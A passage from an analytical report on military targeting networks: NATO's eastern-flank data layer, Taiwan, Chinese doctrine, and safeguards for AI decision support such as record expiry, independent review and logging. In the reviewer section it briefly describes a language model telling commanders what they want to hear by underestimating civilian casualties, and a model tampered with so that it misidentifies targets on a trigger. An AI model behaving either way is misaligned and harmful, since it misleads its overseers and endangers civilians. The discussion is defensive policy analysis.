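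Accounts of the trial differ on who did the work. UA.News' *NATO develops data network for striking targets on eastern flank*, which summarises a Breaking Defense report, credits the US Air Force and allied forces. It adds that one of the radars was an American AN/TPQ-53, built to trace incoming shells, whose data could now help against drones. Romania's defence ministry had announced that US Army specialists worked with its land forces from 19 to 23 November, according to HotNews.ro's *Comandantul Armatei SUA din Europa dă exemplu ce a făcut Armata Română* ("The US Army commander in Europe holds up what the Romanian Army did as an example"). If this was the same trial, it shows that a visiting team of experts can connect the radars quickly, but not whether a Romanian unit could do it alone or reconnect them under jamming.

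The trial also produced a shared picture, which is the easier part of building a kill web. None of these accounts mentions a weapon being fired using the combined data or gives the accuracy of the tracks.

Data did cross borders during the June event. A US Army engineer said that within a week his team had taken in Lithuanian radar data and sent it to Finnish equipment of the kind platoon leaders would use. A few weeks before LandEuro, developers from 12 countries came to Wiesbaden to extend the network, and Britain led a separate event on moving data between national systems. Firing a weapon using shared data would be a harder test. Gent told Rozouvan in May that NATO wanted at least two countries to pass targeting data through the backbone in such a test by the end of the year (*NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test*, 2026). The published accounts of Norrie's speech don't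 report such a test.

| Part of the plan | Shown by early December 2026 | Still a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Shared picture | Three radars joined in Romania; Lithuanian data sent to Finnish equipment | Every sensor in every country |
| Firing on a neighbour's data | No publicly reported test | A test between at least two countries by the end of 2026 |
| Defence against drones | American Merops interceptors in service in Romania | A first capability for the initiative in 2027 |
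| Uncrewed zone | Trials of ground robots in Lithuania and Latvia | A working zone along the flank |
| Faster targeting | Norrie's statement that "days and weeks" have become minutes | Thousands of AI-generated options for attacking targets |

The 2027 date, reported in *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* (Adamowski, 2026), applies only to operations against drones. Starting with drones makes sense given the rise in incursions in Romania, which counted 39 in 2026 up to early December, up from nine in all of 2025, according to Antena 3's *Comandantul trupelor americane din Europa laudă România și o dă ca exemplu* (2026) ("The commander of US troops in Europe praises Romania and holds it up as an example").

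Norrie's figure for faster targeting has the same weakness as the earlier exercise figures. It covers repetitive, data-heavy steps, and he gave no rate of wrong targets. His command trained 492 users and 186 developers in 2026, which suggests serious effort but does not show how well the users catch errors.

Real intrusions are already testing the first step, detection. On 20 November three Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles came down in Poland, and Defence24's *East Front News #122* says this reinforced doubts about the country's ability to detect and intercept them. Justin Bronk of RUSI points to a lack of airborne radars that can find low-flying threats hundreds of kilometres away, according to Gândul's *NATO ezită să trimită noi sisteme de apărare aeriană* ("NATO hesitates to send new air-defence systems"). The curve of the earth hides a drone flying at 100 metres from a radar on a 20-metre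 mast beyond about 60 kilometres. For a radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres, the limit is about 430 kilometres. Better software can't make up for missing airborne radars, although connecting many ground sensors can fill some of the gaps.

### Cost, command and dependence on American suppliers

In July 2026 the allies announced plans to spend more than $40 billion on counter-drone systems over five years, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO unveils $40b anti-drone plan as operator training accelerates*. That is about $8 billion a year for 32 countries, and not all of it is for EFDI. In November NATO opened an online marketplace to speed up purchases (NATO, 2026). Under the plan's cost rule, a weapon should cost less than its target. Cheap interceptors can meet that rule against drones, but the strikes on command posts also need expensive missiles. The war with Iran has left Europe short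 of American ATACMS missiles and Patriot interceptors.

Jim Townsend, a former Pentagon official responsible for NATO, told the Wall Street Journal that members have to "spend the money and train the troops", because the alliance itself can only plan. According to Gândul, diplomats told Politico that another reason for delay is governments' reluctance to put their own air defences under NATO command. After the missiles came down in Poland, Grynkewich agreed to send a surveillance aircraft, but the allies did not agree on sending their own equipment. A nationally owned data layer avoids part of this dispute, because a country can share a radar track without giving up the radar, but the allies still have to decide whose missile to fire at a drone heading for a neighbouring country.

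Rosenberg says frontline countries such as Finland, Poland and the Baltic states would provide most of the units in the uncrewed zone, but admits that NATO still relies heavily on American satellites, intelligence, long-range missiles and command systems. The Pentagon was reviewing its forces in Europe in autumn 2026 and might reduce them. Donahue lost his post in July when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth downgraded it.

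Maven raises a narrower version of the same worry. In December 2025 the Swiss magazine Republik reported on an internal assessment for Switzerland's army that advised against Palantir's software, partly because American access to the data couldn't be ruled out. Palantir disputes the account, and Switzerland is not in NATO. Separate national clouds protect stored data if the countries hold the keys, but they don't help if the software that ranks the targets stops receiving updates or if Washington and Palantir fall out, as the Pentagon and Anthropic did. The open architecture is a safeguard only if a second supplier's software can take over, and the allies could test this by switching Maven off during an exercise.

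Some critics compare the plan to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces went around in 1940. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American group that supports the plan, replies that it is a data network, not a wall. This answers the complaint that the line can't move, but not the worry that an enemy would get around the network, for instance with sabotage or small intrusions that never trigger the decision to fire.

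### Drones in the Taiwan Strait

American planners have a similar idea for Taiwan. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the new commander of US forces in the region, told The Washington Post in June 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". Drones, uncrewed boats and submarines would harass an invasion fleet for a month while larger American forces arrived. According to *Interview with David Ochmanek* (Manea, 2025), the Pentagon needs such a delay because decades of war games have suggested that the old American method of sending expeditionary forces overseas is obsolete against an enemy with mature denial weapons.

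The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, was supposed to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years, but press reports at the deadline put the number in the hundreds. The Taiwan Strait is at least 130 kilometres wide, and Guam, the nearest large American base on US soil, is more than 2,500 kilometres from Taiwan. Small drones like those used in Ukraine would therefore have to be on the island, on nearby ships or on allied territory before the fighting began.

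Taiwan is building part of the network itself. It has truck-mounted anti-ship missiles, and in October 2025 President Lai Ching-te announced T-Dome, a layered air-defence system. His defence minister, Wellington Koo, said it was meant to speed up the link from sensor to shooter. A month later Lai proposed a special budget of about $40 billion over eight years for T-Dome and other weapons, which the opposition majority in parliament then delayed. Like NATO's backbone, T-Dome has to connect American and domestic equipment that different companies built at different times.

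### China's network and its doctrine

China has spent decades building its own denial network. Its DF-21D missile can attack ships about 1,500 kilometres away, and the DF-26 can reach Guam. An aircraft carrier at 30 knots travels about 14 kilometres in the 15 minutes after a satellite photographs it, so hitting a moving ship requires a complete kill chain. China needs satellites, long-range radars and aircraft to find the ship, and communication links to pass on its latest position.

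The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's military says that Beijing expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. That date is a goal for the armed forces and doesn't mean that China has decided to attack. The report also describes possible strikes up to 2,000 nautical miles (3,700 kilometres) from China.

Chinese doctrine treats an opponent's network as the main target. The government's 2015 white paper on military strategy calls for winning "system-vs-system operations" through information dominance and precision strikes. According to a 2018 study by the RAND analyst Jeffrey Engstrom, Chinese military writers want to interrupt the flow of information, destroy key functions such as command and reconnaissance, break the connections between units, and slow the enemy's kill chain. If ships no longer receive good data, Chinese forces don't need to sink all of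 them.

A kill web that can replace lost nodes is partly a response to this doctrine. But American and NATO planners also plan to "break" an enemy's ability to control its forces. Both sides therefore have an incentive to strike early, which worries deterrence theorists. Doctrine doesn't prove that such attacks would work, however. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, and Engstrom studied its officers' writings rather than its forces' record.

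### Land border and open sea

| | NATO's eastern flank | Taiwan and the western Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| What an invader must cross | A land border, partly forest and wetland | At least 130 kilometres of sea |
| Useful range | Short-range drones at the border, missiles for Kaliningrad and Belarus | Short-range drones near Taiwan's beaches, missiles and aircraft over thousands of kilometres |
| Communications | Cables and masts on allied land, plus satellites | Satellites, undersea cables and relay aircraft |
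| Likely hubs | National clouds and headquarters such as Wiesbaden | Headquarters on Taiwan, and US bases in Japan and on Guam |
| Who can deny the area | Both sides | Both sides |

Taiwan's defenders would have more time to assess an approaching force than those on NATO's eastern flank. A landing ship at 15 knots needs almost five hours to cover 130 kilometres, while an armoured column at 54 kilometres an hour reaches a border 20 kilometres away in 22 minutes. But China has practised carrying troops on civilian ferries, and the strait is full of merchant and fishing vessels. Defenders could therefore mistake a civilian ship with hundreds of people on board for a military one, just as they could mistake a tractor for a tank on land.

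On the eastern flank, terrain also limits an attacker's choices. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO's eastern flank is setting the standard for collective defense* describes how Finland's forests, lakes and wetlands would hinder a large invasion, while Poland and the Baltic states are adding ditches, mines and concrete obstacles to more open country. Delaying a column with these obstacles gives the software and its users more time. In the Taiwan Strait, sea mines would do a similar job.

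Satellites matter more in the Pacific than on NATO's eastern flank because American forces there are spread over thousands of kilometres of water. NATO can run fibre-optic cables to its sensors and send crews by road to repair them. Taiwan depends on undersea cables for most of its connections abroad, and when the two serving its Matsu islands broke in February 2023, residents had poor internet for weeks. If Taiwan's network stored data locally, the island could still defend its beaches after losing its undersea cables, but distant American ships and bombers would receive less of that data.

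Mutual denial would also have different results in the two places. If neither side could move near the Baltic border, NATO's defenders would still hold their ground. Supplies could come by land from Poland, though only through the Suwałki Gap, a narrow corridor between Kaliningrad and Belarus. If neither side could sail near Taiwan, an invasion would fail, but the island's imports would also stop. That would help China if it chose a blockade, the option Biddle and Oelrich expected. Rosenberg's claim that EFDI can work in any theatre is therefore more convincing for stopping an invasion than for keeping an island supplied.

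### Reactions in Moscow and Beijing

After Donahue's remark about Kaliningrad, Leonid Slutsky, who chairs the foreign affairs committee of Russia's lower house, said an attack on the region would be an attack on Russia and would bring the retaliation provided for in its nuclear doctrine. In June 2024 Wu Qian, the spokesman for China's defence ministry, responded to the "hellscape" plan by saying that people who want to turn someone else's home into hell should get ready to burn there themselves. China's foreign ministry said the Pentagon's December 2025 report distorted Chinese defence policy to give the United States an excuse to stay militarily dominant.

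These statements are meant to deter, so they are weak evidence of what either government privately believes about the networks. Slutsky commands no forces, and he reacted to a threat against Russian territory, not to sensors in Latvia. Still, his answer fits the theory's prediction that strikes behind the border cause more alarm than defences at the border.

Shipping routes are another source of tension. In late 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway reportedly contacted Vladimir Putin to assure him that they did not intend to block Russian shipping in the Baltic. According to Defence24, about 60% of Russia's maritime transport passes through that sea, and missiles that can keep a landing fleet away from Estonia can also reach tankers.

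## Safeguards and rules for targeting support

The United States has a policy on weapons that select their own targets, but it doesn't cover Maven or other software that recommends targets to people. The law of war still applies to anyone who approves an attack based on such a recommendation. But it doesn't specify how old an image may be, how long a review must take or what the screen must show, so armies largely decide these things for themselves.

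### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

The Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced a version from 2012. It covers autonomous weapons and also semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, both kinds must pass reviews to ensure that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

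The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it detects possible targets and points them out to its operator. Recognition software is therefore covered when it is part of a missile launcher, but the same software is not covered when it runs in a headquarters and supplies targets to a hundred launchers, where an error could do far more harm.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the revision will matter only if it updates the definition of "autonomous weapon system". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated. But a better definition would not by itself bring Maven under the directive.

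The military's targeting doctrine does apply to decision support. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change. According to NDTV, the new text warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible whatever tool they use. It also anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them.

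### How decision support differs from an autonomous weapon

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report, compares the two kinds of system.

| | Autonomous weapon | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| Role in targeting | Carries out the attack | Helps people list targets, plan attacks and assess damage |
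| How a wrong identification causes harm | The weapon attacks unless something stops it | A person believes the output and acts on it |
| When people judge whether an attack is lawful | Before they switch the weapon on | After they see the output |
| Main legal worry | The situation changes once the weapon is on | People rely too heavily on the output |

The same system can serve as decision support or as an autonomous weapon. The Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system does. Blanchard and Bruun warn that decision support can become an autonomous weapon in practice if the operator passively approves whatever appears on the screen. They suggest that policymakers look at how an army uses a system, including how it connects to weapons and who has the authority to approve an attack.

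In a memo published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending Directive 3000.09 to decision support. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each attack. People would carefully review every target the software generates at every stage of the process. The system would keep readable records, and lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare".

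The staffing would be manageable. If a headquarters spent five minutes on each target at each of four stages, 1,000 targets a day would take 333 hours, or 28 people on twelve-hour shifts. Defining "carefully" is harder. An officer who took 20 seconds to confirm that a target was a man could claim to have reviewed him. Air-defence crews would need a different rule, since they may have two minutes for the whole process. Naming an accountable person helps only if that person can see the evidence and refuse. Otherwise, they would be blamed for decisions they could not control.

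The directive's history shows that a requirement to review weapons also needs a procedure for starting the review. Paul Scharre, a researcher who has long followed the policy, told Breaking Defense that the 2012 version required reviews of certain weapons but didn't explain how to start one. The 2023 version added the procedure.

### Keeping target records up to date

An expiry date would remove a target from the approved list after a set period unless someone confirmed it again. This is meant to catch outdated data. The school at Minab had been separate from the naval base for at least nine years, so any expiry period shorter than that would have required at least one new check. The period could vary with the target. A runway's use rarely changes, so a check every three years might be enough, but a building in a town might need one every six months.

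The workload depends mostly on how long a target can go between checks. If a database holds 20,000 targets and each check takes an hour, a one-year limit would require about 12 full-time analysts and a three-year limit about four.

Minab also shows how expiry dates could fail, since several reviewers left the entry uncorrected. An analyst who clicks "confirm" on entries without checking them gives each a new date, which makes an old mistake look recently checked. To prevent this, the database could reject a renewal unless the analyst attaches an image or report newer than the last one.

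With forced re-verification, the software would check targets just before an attack and block any with an old record until someone had looked at recent evidence. This addresses a different fault, which is that people see warnings and ignore them, as CENTCOM's commanders reportedly did before Minab. If 300 of 1,000 targets had old records and each check took 15 minutes, twenty people could finish in less than four hours. A commander could override the block in an emergency, but the system would record the commander's name and reason.

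The review by Romeo and Conti mentioned earlier supports this approach, since it found that designs work best when they make people verify the output. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), legal researcher Anna Greipl expects such restrictions to help but not suffice, because the software's designers build in assumptions that a reviewer may share. For example, software that looks for threatening movement may flag a disabled man because he walks unusually, and a soldier who also finds his walk suspicious will confirm the error.

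Software can also search for contradictions. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that automatically comparing targets with public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. The final decision should stay with the person, because an opponent could label its headquarters as a school on a public map. Palantir reportedly built tools for re-reviewing targets after Minab. Such tools could have caught the Minab error only if they compared the entry with a source outside the target database.

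Showing the age of the data on the main screen would be easier than any of these checks. It would make it harder to mistake an old entry for a new one, which is how Maven may have "laundered" the Minab record. The nearest historical evidence comes from the USS Vincennes, whose crew misread information that the large screens didn't show.

Targeting software may report 98% confidence that a picture shows a two-storey building, but that figure doesn't cover who uses the building. If a screen puts "98%" next to "naval headquarters", an officer may read this as 98% confidence that the building is a naval headquarters. It would be safer to show the software's confidence in the picture separately from the date and source of the claim about the building's use. The figure also has to be accurate, because an inflated one makes over-trust worse. Armies can test its accuracy only by checking a sample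 of labels, and they have to repeat the test when the weather, terrain or enemy changes.

### Reviewers who can disagree

An independent second review is meant to catch mistakes that everyone on a network shares. The reviewer should work from the original images and reports, without seeing the software's label or knowing what the commander wants. Junior officers sometimes tell their superiors what they want to hear, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a language model may do the same with its users, for instance by underestimating civilian casualties when a higher estimate would hinder the mission.

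They also describe a model that an enemy has tampered with so that it misidentifies targets only when it encounters a certain trigger. Ordinary accuracy tests could miss this, but a reviewer who looks at the picture without seeing the model's label might notice the error.

An analyst noticed the change at Minab, which is some evidence that a second look works, but the analyst's note never reached the target database. A second reviewer therefore needs the power to suspend an entry immediately, even if someone else later decides whether to delete it.

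Training addresses over-trust that comes from not knowing how a machine fails. The West Point cadets, who had all studied AI, followed wrong advice less often than civilians, though the experiment couldn't show that their education was the reason. Training can also do harm, as it did when the Army taught Patriot crews to trust their system. Training should cover the machine's typical errors and include exercises in which the right answer is to reject its advice.

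Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, prefers training and testing to a general rule that a person must be "in the loop", which she thinks creates a false sense of security. She points out that F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer handles the take-off more reliably than they do. This shows that human control isn't always safer, but the example doesn't transfer easily to targeting, because engineers can test a launch many times and see at once whether it worked. Nobody gets such clear feedback on whether a building was a headquarters, especially after a missile has destroyed it.

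A limit on tempo would tie the number of planned attacks to the number of people available to review them. If a command required 15 minutes of review for each planned target, one reviewer could handle 48 in a twelve-hour shift. To attack more targets, a commander would have to find more reviewers or wait. The limit shouldn't apply to intercepting incoming missiles. In support of a limit, Blanchard and Bruun argue that faster attacks leave less time for better information to arrive. But extra time would not have saved the school if reviewers had only reread the same record.

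Civilian-protection staff look for evidence that civilians use a building, whereas targeting analysts look for enemy use. They also maintain the no-strike lists, which can be used to check the target database if they are up to date. According to NDTV, the April doctrine includes new material on reducing civilian harm, but the Pentagon had by then cut many of the people who do that work, including most of CENTCOM's team. Nobody from the team reviewed the school, which is a good reason to restore the posts, though a full team might still have missed the error.

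### Logs and reports of near misses

Logs let investigators find the cause of a mistake, as the computer tapes from the Vincennes did, but they don't prevent the first mistake. For a targeting network, a useful log would record what the software recommended, which data it used, what the officer opened and for how long. Without the last two, nobody can tell whether the officer reviewed the recommendation or just approved it.

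Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want to preserve language models' written reasoning. This would help investigators, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what determined its answer. The log therefore also needs the original inputs and the exact version of the model, so that investigators can rerun the case.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft law that would require records of how systems select targets and a central collection of reports on failures and near misses. Accident investigations can't show how often systems make errors, but near-miss reports would help. If officers reported every wrong recommendation they caught, analysts could see which sensors or records produced the most errors. They would still have to check a random sample of approved targets to find the errors that nobody caught.

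### Which rules are binding

The law of armed conflict requires every army to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions before attacking. Greipl notes that the treaty rule on precautions refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which implies a human being.

The more specific rules have gaps. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to review the legality of new weapons. Blanchard and Bruun consider it unclear how far this requirement covers decision-support software. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to review any such software that is built into a weapon or influences how people use one. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own policy.

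| Text | Applies to decision support? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Yes | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No | Within the Pentagon, which can revise it |
| US targeting doctrine (April 2026) | Yes | Official guidance for US forces, but not a law |
| Senate draft defence act (June 2026) | Yes, it covers military AI as well as weapons | Only if Congress passes it |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Yes | No |
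| UN draft text on autonomous weapons | No, though some of its measures would suit it | No |

The Senate draft would write the "human judgment" standard into law and require that people be able to supervise and stop the systems. The House version, according to Liang, is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* reported on 17 November 2026 that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check these systems, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

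Suppliers can also set rules. In early 2026, Anthropic tried to keep its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance by refusing contract changes that would have removed them. The Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive measures. Neither limit would have stopped Maven from recommending targets to people.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI well enough that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. The declaration is a political commitment and is not legally binding. By late 2024 more than 50 governments had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not.

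Since 2016, a UN expert group in Geneva has discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members disagree even about the basic standard for human involvement. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, while Britain's military uses "appropriate human oversight". Neither the British nor the American standard specifies how much human involvement is appropriate.

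The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Any new protocol would bind only the states that accept it, and would take effect six months after the twentieth state accepts it. The group's mandate covers only weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, but its draft text contains ideas that would suit decision support. Kahn notes that the draft mentions automation bias, and Blanchard and Bruun point to its measures on audit trails and investigations.

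In June 2025 no international forum was dedicated to rules for decision support, although some policymakers and campaigners were calling for a response. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options. States could add the subject to the existing talks, which would save time but might overload them because they don't focus on AI. They could start a separate process, which would take more resources and might produce conflicting rules for a system like Patriot that fits both categories. Or they could cover decision support only in general statements on military AI, which would be easier to agree on but would probably lack detailed safeguards.

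### Agreements between opponents

The safeguards described so far make mistaken attacks less likely, but they don't stop a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. A hotline can help if there is time to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A call could explain why launchers are leaving their shelters, but it wouldn't help a crew with a missile two minutes away.

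Advance notice of exercises reduces the chance that one side's software or officers will mistake a drill for preparations for war. Under the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building rules, states agreed to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops. For a kill web, a useful notice would also include when many radars will switch on or launchers will disperse. But exercises can also hide preparations for an attack, as Russia's did in 2022, and the Vienna Document exempts snap exercises from advance notice.

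Separating nuclear command links from the conventional network would lower the risk that an attack on one is mistaken for an attack on the other. But it would also remove the deterrent that shared satellites provide when an attacker knows they are shared. Separation can therefore make a conventional attack more tempting, unless the conventional network can survive it.

The Senate draft would also ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but the ban would not cover using AI to choose nuclear targets. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

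Neither side can verify such promises by inspecting software. A country could show inspectors a program that waits for human approval and install a different one after they leave. It would also be reluctant to show them the real program, because they might learn how to deceive it. Inspectors can more easily check physical things, such as the number, range and position of launchers. They can also watch an exercise, but a crew that waits for permission in front of inspectors may not wait in a war.

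An unverifiable limit can still protect the side that adopts it from accidents by its own forces, as the experts in the South China Sea game argued. This argument is strongest for safeguards that barely slow targeting, such as correcting target records in peacetime, and weaker for limits on tempo, which a commander will be reluctant to accept if he thinks the enemy has none.
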